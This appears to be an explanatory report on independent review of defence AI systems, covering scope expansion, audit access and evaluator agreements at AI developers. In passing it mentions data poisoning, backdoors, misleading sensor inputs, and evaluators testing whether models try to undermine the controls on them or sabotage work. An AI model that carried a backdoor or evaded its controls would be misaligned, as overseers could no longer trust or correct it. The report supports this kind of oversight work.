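# Independent review of dual-use AI systems in defence: finding misuse, adversary capture and unauthorised expansion of scope

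## Dual-use AI in defence and what it means to review it

Armed forces and intelligence services use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort drone and satellite images, plan supplies, draft paperwork and suggest targets. Some of these systems come from defence contractors, and others are commercial models, such as Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT, that are also available to the public. A defence-relevant AI system is any AI that armed forces, intelligence services or their contractors rely on.

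Independent review is the examination of such a system by a person or body that does not build, buy or operate it, or answer to anyone who does. To catch problems before they hurt somebody, the reviewer looks for harmful uses, signs that an adversary has taken over the system or is misleading it, and use that has spread beyond what anyone approved.

### Two meanings of "dual-use"

The term "dual-use" comes from weapons control. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, trace it to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Specialists in arms and export control still use it in roughly that sense, for technology with both civilian and military uses. DJI's small drones are an example. Farmers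 and photographers buy them, and fighters have flown them on a massive scale in Ukraine, although DJI says it opposes turning its products into weapons.

In debates about technology and society, "dual-use" has a broader meaning. It covers anything with a good or harmless main purpose that could also be used for harm its developers did not intend, whether or not the military is involved. Boulanin and colleagues cite an experiment showing that generative AI for drug discovery could also design new toxic molecules.

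A system can be dual-use in one sense and not in the other. Payroll software that serves both a defence ministry and a supermarket has civilian and military uses but poses little threat. A targeting program that only an army would buy has no civilian use, yet an officer could use it against political opponents. A reviewer who relies only on an export-control list may therefore spend time on the payroll software and miss the risk of an officer misusing the targeting program.

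Boulanin and colleagues think AI differs in degree from other dual-use products because it lets people with little skill do things that used to take experts, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, and do them at a much larger scale. One can object that almost everything is dual-use, and they accept the comparison with ordinary products. Ten years ago, for example, Toyota found that its pick-up trucks had become the favourite vehicles of the terrorist group ISIS.

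### How widely armed forces use AI

The best public figures on AI use in defence come from the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI tools. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that the number of personnel using such tools had grown from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts this at about 43% of a workforce of 3.5 million.

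It is less clear what the 1.5 million figure refers to. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported it as the number of daily users. In September, the senior Pentagon official James Mazol said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil at all, and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. Mazol also gave an earlier date for the 80,000 figure, the start of President Trump's second term, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure from another official that exceeds Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform. Use has clearly grown fast, but all of these numbers come from officials promoting the programme, and the count of regular users could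 be off by a factor of three.

User counts also provide little information about what people do with the tools. The department introduced GenAI.mil for back-office work. Michael's example was a report to Congress that once took 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. By spring 2026 staff had used the platform to create 100,000 agents, AI programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. At the end of August the department added ChatGPT and Grok. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, described the change as pushing AI deeper into everyday military work. Mazol said that the most capable models would also go onto the secret and top-secret networks, so the platform is moving, with official approval, from paperwork towards much more sensitive material.

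The Maven Smart System is closer to combat. Made by Palantir, it grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon image-recognition programme, and it combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported from the same conference that its users had doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said there that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, which is more than 340 a day. "Helped" could mean anything from finding a target to handling administrative work, so the figure is evidence of scale but not of how far the software shaped any single strike.

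Other countries publish less. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ukraine used Palantir software to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence during the liberation of Kherson, and how Israel used the Lavender and Gospel systems to find targets. In China, researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations. The paper cites an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023, though this is a poor guide to spending in 2026. It also notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their bans on military use of their models, which lets smaller states license AI they could not afford to build.

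US policy favours speed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", but forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for the proposed command.

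### A flood-relief tool that comes to find people

An invented case helps to distinguish the main terms. Suppose an army's engineers, who help after floods, buy a tool that puts the most urgent drone images first, such as those showing a broken bridge, a blocked road or a family on a roof. The defence ministry approves the tool for use by the engineers in flooded districts during declared emergencies, with a human coordinator who reads the list and sends the boats.

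That approval sets the tool's permitted scope, meaning the users, data, functions, targets, places, degree of autonomy and legal basis it covers. The scope statement is the written record of this scope. Scope expansion is any use that goes beyond it.

Over the next two years, the tool changes. The data office agrees to keep the images after each flood because the supplier wants them for training. The IT department opens accounts for a border unit that needs to know which roads have washed away. The supplier sends an update that lets the tool recognise the same person in several images, and a contracting officer accepts it as a routine upgrade. Then an analyst in the border unit asks the tool to find a particular man.

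Whether the expansion that led to that night was authorised depends on how it happened. If the minister had read a full proposal, taken legal advice and amended the scope statement, it would be authorised, even if it was unwise. If the analyst had borrowed an engineer's password, it would plainly be unauthorised. In the story as told, every step was signed off, but no signatory saw the whole change. If none of them had the authority to approve searches for individuals, the expansion is unauthorised even if the paperwork looks in order. The case is harder if a general had that authority but saw only a request for a few more accounts. The general then approved the new use on paper, but nobody ever judged it. A reviewer who checks only for missing signatures will pass both cases.

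Boulanin and colleagues define misuse as intentional use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. This definition works for civilian products but fits armed forces poorly. Every DJI drone that carries a grenade would count as misused because DJI objects to that use, even if the soldier flying it breaks no law. In a defence review, the maker's wishes are one criterion, alongside the law and the harm done, and misuse is better understood as deliberate use for harmful ends.

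Under this definition, misuse can occur without scope expansion. An engineer with a valid account could use the flood tool during a real flood to record which villagers are meeting at a critic's house, and a loosely written scope statement might allow it. A rescue team that uses the tool to look for hikers in a forest fire has exceeded the permitted scope without harming anyone, but it still needs approval because nobody has checked whether the tool works in smoke.

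Adversaries pose a separate risk because they can capture or manipulate a system. Capture means that an outsider or insider gains lasting control over a system, its model or its access rights. A foreign agency has captured the flood tool if it steals the supplier's administrator password and can then watch every image and replace the model. Manipulation means changing the system's output by tampering with its data or inputs, which does not require lasting control. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes two forms of manipulation. Data poisoning corrupts the training data so that the model learns something wrong, while misleading inputs, such as false sensor readings, are fed to the system during operations. A smuggler who learns that the tool does not detect anyone under a blue tarpaulin can manipulate it cheaply by hiding people under one.

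### Decision support and weapons

The flood tool is a decision-support system, which is software that finds, ranks or recommends options and leaves the formal decision to a person. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a military example. Analysts ask a system to find targets, and it uses intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts to produce a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the system recalculates using aircraft that are already nearby and warns that their munition has a larger blast radius. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

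People make every formal decision in that sequence, but they choose from a list the software drew up, often under time pressure and with little chance to check it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", and they reject the common assumption that decision support is safe because a person makes the final decision.

US policy treats weapons quite differently, under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they are fielded for operational use. A later version must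 go through the whole review again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it outside the original approval. This rule against expanding scope without review applies only to weapons that need such approval.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover the flood tool and its drones. Oddly, it covers software that prioritises targets inside a missile launcher, because that software is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but not software that does the same job on a commander's laptop, which counts as decision support. Arming the flood drones would not necessarily trigger senior review by the three officials. If an operator chose each target, the drones would be semi-autonomous, and ordinary acquisition rules would apply instead.

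Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision support. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* is more cautious and asks for tighter definitions, arguing that people routinely confuse the existing categories. The White House memorandum ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days of June 5, 2026. That deadline passed in September, apparently without a new public version.

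Decision-support tools are subject to some checks, since the same memorandum calls for testing of AI systems across the national security agencies. But a reviewer can expect the file on an autonomous weapon to contain senior approvals, test results and a legal review, while the file on a decision-support tool may contain much less, partly because of a gap in the law on weapons reviews. The reviewer may have to start by working out what anyone approved.

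### Evaluation, audit, inspection and oversight

People use these four words loosely. Directive 3000.09, for instance, requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but its glossary does not define "audit". The words refer to different activities, and each would reveal different things about the flood tool.

An evaluation tests what a system can do and how well. The evaluator runs the tool on a set of images and counts what it finds and misses. This would reveal that the tool can now follow one person across images, which no one mentioned when the ministry bought it, but it would not reveal that the border unit has accounts on it.

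An audit compares records and conduct with a standard set in advance, such as a law, a contract or the scope statement. An auditor with the access logs would find the border unit within an afternoon, but could read every log and still miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The logs would look normal until someone used the trigger.

During an inspection, the inspector visits the operations room, watches the staff at work and checks that the installed version is the approved one. Only an inspection will find an extra terminal that appears in no document. Inspections are less effective when staff know the date, because they can hide the terminal beforehand.

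Standing oversight is a continuing authority to ask questions, receive reports and order any of the other checks. Directive 3000.09 provides part of this internally. Besides testing before fielding, it requires monitoring afterwards to detect when changes in a system or its surroundings call for new tests. The officials responsible all work for the department that buys and uses the weapons, so they are not independent in the sense meant here, however rigorous they may be.

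The four also need different kinds of access. An evaluator can do a good deal with a working copy of the model. An auditor needs logs, contracts and approvals, some of them classified. An inspector needs to be let into the site. An oversight body needs a right to return that the organisation under review cannot withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

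## Choosing the reviewer and securing access

A ministry that wants the flood tool reviewed could ask its own responsible-AI staff, the military's testers, its inspector general, the national auditors, the body that oversees the intelligence services, a technical evaluator or a law firm. These reviewers answer to different people and can see different evidence, so they would probably find different problems.

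### Seven candidates compared

Who appoints and pays the reviewer matters because a reviewer who needs the ministry's next contract has a reason to judge it leniently. The reviewer's security clearance, which is official permission to see secret material, limits how much of the evidence they can read. Besides access to the model and the logs, the reviewer needs to talk to staff to learn what nobody wrote down. A right to publish makes a bad result harder to suppress. Somebody must also have the power to stop the system, though this is rarely the reviewer.

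The table gives the usual position of each candidate, with US rules where countries differ.

| Reviewer | Who appoints and pays | Clearances | Access to model, logs and staff | Right to publish | Power to halt use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal responsible-AI office | The defence department | Yes | Broad on paper, but units must cooperate | Only with the department's approval | Advisory, unless leaders delegate more |
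| Military test office | The president appoints the director; the department sets the staffing | Yes | Working systems and test data; less on daily use | Reports to Congress, partly classified | None over systems in use; major weapons need its report before full production |
| Inspector general | The president appoints, the Senate confirms, Congress funds | Yes | Legal right to records and staff; few AI specialists | Yes, minus classified parts | None; can recommend changes and refer crimes to prosecutors |
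| National audit office | The legislature funds it; its head has a long fixed term | Some staff | Legal right to records; seldom tests models | Yes, minus classified parts | None |
| Intelligence oversight body | Parliament or government, depending on the country | Highest | Intelligence records and staff; other military use may fall outside its remit | Limited | Varies; some bodies can refuse a warrant |
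| Technical evaluator | Usually the AI developer | Seldom, unless arranged | Best on the model; the contract decides the rest | As the contract allows | None |
| Outside law firm | Usually the organisation under review | Case by case | Documents and interviews; must hire technical help | The client decides | None |

The responsible-AI office is not independent, because it answers to the department that buys and uses the systems. But its staff may know better than any outsider which projects are in trouble and which units keep asking for more accounts, so a reviewer should interview them early.

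A law firm has a similar problem if the organisation under review hires it. The client sets the questions, can usually keep the advice confidential and decides what the public reads. Microsoft hired a firm on these terms in 2025, after press reports about an Israeli military unit's use of its cloud services. The same lawyers would be far more independent if a parliamentary committee hired them.

In 1983 Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief tester, so that someone other than a weapon's buyers would report on how it performs in realistic conditions. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. But testers mostly check whether a system works, so they might give the altered flood tool high marks because it finds the man the analyst is looking for.

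An inspector general can demand records, interview staff and take complaints from insiders, so the office is a natural place for a worried engineer to go. But the office is not fully independent. US law lets the defence secretary stop an inquiry that touches sensitive operations or intelligence, provided Congress is told, and the president can dismiss an inspector general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others.

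The national audit office comes closest to full independence. In the United States it works for Congress, and its head serves a single 15-year term. But its auditors usually study programmes and paperwork, so they would need help to find a backdoor.

Intelligence oversight bodies have the best clearances, and a few can block an activity before it starts. In Britain, for example, senior judges must approve warrants for the most intrusive surveillance. Such a judge might never review the flood tool, because the border analyst who searched for the man did not ask for a warrant.

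Of the seven candidates, a technical evaluator is the most likely to find hidden behaviour in a model, but it usually needs the developer's agreement to get access. The candidates with the strongest legal position tend to understand the technology least. A ministry or parliament can get around this by putting an audit office or inspector general in charge and having that body hire the evaluator. The evaluator then reports to that body and depends on it for its fee.

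### The audit office's study of the Pentagon

The best recent evidence on internal review is *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on October 14, 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. It deals with "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's effort to keep AI systems safe, trustworthy and lawful. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer writes the guidance and oversees the effort, while the military services and defence agencies, which the Pentagon calls "components", do most of the work. In 2022 the Pentagon divided that work into 64 tasks, or "lines of effort".

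GAO surveyed ten components and asked each about one use of AI, such as automatic target recognition or AI agents. Ten is under 3% of the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February 2026, and the results cannot be generalised to the rest.

Even so, GAO found that the central effort was performing poorly. Four years after the department set the 64 tasks, 29 were unfinished. It had filled only 3 of 10 responsible-AI posts. The council where components were supposed to settle problems together did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025. GAO also found gaps in the tools available for classified work and in what suppliers reveal about their products.

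The lack of tools for checking models on classified networks is probably the most worrying gap for a reviewer. Few outsiders will be able to examine the commercial models on the Pentagon's secret networks, and Pentagon staff lack some of the tools to check them there. Suppliers' lack of transparency makes this worse, because officials cannot tell a reviewer what data went into a model, or what changed in the last update, if they do not know themselves.

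The study's figures show that much of the department's planned internal checking was not in place. They are weaker evidence of harm, because an empty post does not prove that anyone misused a system, and someone in the post might not have noticed misuse anyway. Some of the 29 unfinished tasks may also have lost their purpose when the department adopted a new AI strategy in January 2026.

Until August 2025 the chief AI officer reported to the deputy defence secretary. The department then placed the post under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who has publicly promoted the rapid growth in the department's use of AI. Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division was supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while removing policy and regulatory barriers. These aims can coexist, but they make it awkward for a junior official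 to tell a superior that a popular tool should be switched off.

GAO recommended that the chief AI officer define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and address the staffing shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier AI recommendations, which reflects the audit office's main weakness, that it cannot make anyone act.

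### The inspector general and the test office

Two years earlier, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's ...* (2024) was meant to cover both how the same AI office made policy and how it bought and developed AI. The evaluators found the policy so incomplete that they dropped the work on buying and development, saying they would consider it for a future evaluation. The decision was reasonable, but it left out the part most likely to reveal scope expansion, because purchasing is where somebody accepts a supplier's update as routine.

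The office should have had a founding directive setting out its powers by June 1, 2022, but the directive was still a draft in June 2024. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across the department and a shortage of staff to publish policies. Officials from the AI office and the department's information office said the missing policy had caused confusion about who was responsible for what. When responsibilities are unclear, a border unit can collect approvals from several people who each assume somebody else has checked the whole plan.

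The office neither agreed nor disagreed with the DoD Inspector General's two recommendations. Before the final report appeared, it produced an overdue plan for carrying out its AI strategy, and the inspector general closed that recommendation. The recommendation about the directive, which was also overdue, stayed open. GAO's 2026 study cites a completed directive, so the department eventually finished it. The evaluation may have helped, although drafting had begun long before.

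According to the evaluation, the Responsible AI Toolkit, which helps project teams identify and track problems, was voluntary. An independent reviewer therefore cannot assume that a project has a completed assessment on file, or that a missing one broke a rule.

The military test office lost staff over the same period. In a memorandum of May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size. Hegseth argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the fielding of weapons, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work may well have been redundant, but the office lost expert testers seven months before the department opened GenAI.mil to its whole workforce, which sharply increased the number of AI users.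 The director still reports to Congress, but the office is only partly independent of the defence secretary, who can halve its staff.

### How much access is enough

A reviewer who used a chatbot for an afternoon and one who spent months reading training records can both say they "had access". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to tell such cases apart in audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. Each higher level gives readers more reason to trust the audit's conclusions.

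| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice; proposed as the starting point for advanced AI |
| 2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Take still less for granted, across more of the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
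| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor may need access to the inside of the model, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance documents and interviews with staff. The amount of access should depend on the audit's scope and on how confident the auditor has to be in the conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging a whole organisation by testing one part of it, which they call an abstraction error. Testing only the flood tool's image software would be such an error, so a defence reviewer needs access to the user organisation as well as to the supplier.

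An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks. The paper recommends that every conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. For example, a favourable report on the flood tool would lapse when the supplier's update enabled the tool to recognise the same person in several images.

To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would have them disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between industry and audit jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a separate body would check the auditors themselves. Several of the authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more audits. That does not make the scale wrong, but armed forces have yet to show that it works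 for them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into government purchasing, with especially strong ones for defence. Before signing a contract, a ministry can refuse to buy from a supplier that will not open its records. Once the contract is signed and the engineers depend on the tool, the supplier can treat each request for access as a favour.

### What Anthropic gave METR

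On October 15, 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced unusually deep access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and desks, and they can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories fixed beforehand, but it also decides whether a particular sentence belongs in one. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

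Three weeks later, METR's first results under this access showed how the redaction rule works in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

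Readers therefore know that the conclusions rest partly on evidence they cannot see. This is much better than a silent omission, though they still have to take METR's word for that evidence. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where noted, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions. The later study went deeper into one company's research, which may explain why so much more of it was secret. If so, defence reviewers should expect the best evidence to be the hardest to publish.

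A reviewer can at least judge the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model, it read the unredacted version and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether the public reasons for them were sound. An auditor with security clearance could do the same for a defence ministry and tell parliament whether redactions made on national security grounds protected secrets or hid embarrassing information.

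Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer, because METR relies on an agreement, while the bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares it have legal authority to work inside banks.

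METR has nonetheless published a finding that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and other internal data. The published finding is some evidence that METR does not merely repeat what Anthropic tells it, though one such finding does not prove independence.

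Payment is a further difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Yet it has engaged the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps governments use AI, so a defence ministry that hired it as a reviewer would first have to find out whether it had helped to install the system.

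### What OpenAI gave four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The programme the company announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It admits staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a separate task.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff have six weeks, from early December, to study OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, read the models' raw written reasoning and review records of earlier training and tests. They can request more access, subject to OpenAI's approval. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members. Transluce takes no payment, but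 OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace.

OpenAI reads Transluce's report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can disclose what access it was refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears appeals if Transluce and the company disagree. A defence ministry could similarly send the full report to a parliamentary committee with security clearance.

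Apollo Research has longer, with six evaluators for four months. It is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz quotes another condition that would matter a great deal in a defence review (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement.

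Suppose a reviewer may publish a claim from an interview only if the ministry confirms it or the logs support it. If an engineer says that the border unit has been using the flood tool to look for a man, the ministry could decline to confirm it, and the reviewer would have to find the search in the logs before publishing. The rule guards against gossip and mistakes, but it may also stop a reviewer who has interviews but no logs from publishing a true account.

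Contact with staff is restricted as well. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

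The other two assessors have different roles. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. It may be valuable, but a firm that mainly helps the developer improve its product is closer to a consultant than to an independent reviewer.

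One of the arrangements was soon in dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo had accused OpenAI of narrowing the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but they learned of the disagreement within three weeks of the programme's announcement because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work.

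OpenAI's terms also let the company ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay is sensible if a report describes a weakness that an attacker could use. A delay with no end date is more damaging, because the system may have changed by the time anyone reads the report. A defence contract should therefore set a maximum delay and let the reviewer say publicly that a report is awaiting publication.

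On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, METR's position at Anthropic looks closest to the second level. The terms for Apollo and Transluce go beyond what outside testers used to get, but each agreement covers too little of the company to reach that level. More importantly for defence, all these agreements concern what happens inside the developer. An evaluator in OpenAI's offices can learn how a model behaves in training, but would need separate permission from the Pentagon to learn which officers use it on a classified network and what they ask it to do.

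### Does outside review cost too much time and secrecy?

Military officials have good reasons to worry about delay. A unit under drone attack cannot wait a year for software that might protect it, and audits can be very slow. A 2024 Senate committee report led to a GAO study that came out in October 2026. By then GenAI.mil had launched and spread across the department.

The Pentagon made the opposite argument in 2022, claiming that Responsible AI would speed up adoption because people who trust a system are less hesitant to use it. That is plausible, but it is a rationale for the policy, not a measurement of its effect. The GAO and inspector general's findings weaken the complaint that checks hold AI back. In the cases they describe, the department was late with its own policies, left posts empty and still expanded its use of AI very quickly.

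Whether a review must finish before anyone can use the system should depend on the size of the change. A six-week study seems reasonable before the flood tool gains the ability to follow individuals, especially as the engineers can keep using the old version, but it would be impractical for every software update. For smaller changes, the reviewer can work alongside the users and read the logs as they accumulate. In a real emergency, a minister could approve a system without review, provided that the approval has an expiry date and the minister's name on it.

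Secrecy is also a serious concern, because a reviewer may hold details of weaknesses that a hostile intelligence service would want, and small nonprofits are easier to attack than defence ministries. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of its paid computing credits. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

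Six more people with clearances add only modest exposure for a system as widely used as Maven, but the headcount somewhat understates the risk because a reviewer who can read all the logs may see more than almost any ordinary user. The sensible precaution is to keep the secret material where it is. Anthropic and OpenAI both have evaluators work on the premises with company equipment, and Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive records to only part of an audit team. On-site work may let the host watch what the reviewer opens, so the terms should forbid the host from using that information to steer the review.

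The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to limit publication than to deny access to every outsider. A ministry that says no outsider can be trusted with a system, not even a cleared auditor working in a locked room, is asking to be exempt from review altogether.

### Terms for reviewing the flood tool

For the flood tool, parliament could put the national audit office in charge and pay for the work from the office's budget. To test the image software, the auditors would hire two cleared specialists who had not worked for the supplier or the ministry in the past two years.

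The appointment letter would give the reviewer a working copy of the current model, the supplier's record of updates, the list of accounts and the complete access logs. They could speak to any engineer, analyst or contractor without giving the ministry a list of names. They could also return without notice, because the border unit might stop searching for people during the review and start again afterwards.

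The ministry would have 30 days to propose redactions, but only to protect sources, operations or weaknesses it had not yet fixed. A cleared parliamentary committee would settle disputes and receive the full report. The auditors could always publish that the ministry had refused a request.

The auditors could send an urgent warning to the minister, who would have 72 hours to suspend the border accounts or explain in writing why they should stay open. The engineers' accounts would keep working in the meantime. The auditors could not switch the tool off themselves, because they are poorly placed to judge what happens to a family on a roof when it stops working.

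Even with all this access, the auditors need a standard to compare the logs with. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" advanced AI for risks that nobody has settled how to measure, such as AI escaping human control. Scope expansion is easier to audit, provided that somebody wrote down who could use the tool and for what. An auditor can then check, for example, whether a border analyst was allowed to search for a particular man.

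## Writing down the permitted scope: Project Maven as an example

To judge whether the border analyst's search was permitted, the auditors need a scope statement written before the search took place. Without one, they can only ask people what the tool is for, and people tend to describe how they use it now.

Outsiders have no such baseline for most US military AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) notes that the Pentagon, unlike most federal agencies, does not have to keep and publish an inventory of its AI uses. GAO chose its Pentagon cases by consulting a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. It also found that suppliers sometimes brought AI to agencies that had set no specific requirements for it. Without an original request to compare against, nobody can later show that the use has changed unless somebody wrote down the purpose at the time of purchase.

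### A scope statement for the flood tool

The ministry could write each line of its scope statement in either of the ways below. A busy official might readily sign the vague version because nobody could violate it.

| Line | Vague entry | Checkable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Authorised personnel | The 40 engineers on the attached list; accounts close within a day of a transfer |
| Data | Drone imagery and other relevant data | Images from the engineers' six drones during a declared flood; deleted after 30 days; never used for training |
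| Functions | Supports emergency response | Sorts images by urgency; does not match faces or follow a person between images |
| People or objects searched for | Items of interest | Broken bridges, blocked roads, flooded buildings and people in danger; never a particular individual |
| Places | Affected areas | The districts named in the emergency declaration |
| Degree of autonomy | Human in the loop | The tool only sorts; a coordinator opens every image before deciding where to send a boat |
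| Connected systems | Works with other government systems | Receives images from the drone server and sends the list to the rescue desk; no other connections |
| Model version | Latest version | Version 3.2, with the fingerprint recorded on the day of approval |
| Legal basis | Applicable law | The named section of the flood-relief act, and the minister's signed order |
| Expiry date | Until no longer required | March 31 next year; all accounts stop working then unless the minister signs again |

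No log could show a breach of the vague entries, even though they sound responsible. "Authorised personnel" covers anyone with an account, so the border unit qualified once the IT department gave it access. A coordinator who approved 300 images an hour without opening any would still count as a "human in the loop". Before anyone signs, the ministry could give the draft and a sample of logs to two auditors separately. If they disagree about whether a particular search was allowed, the entry covering it needs rewriting.

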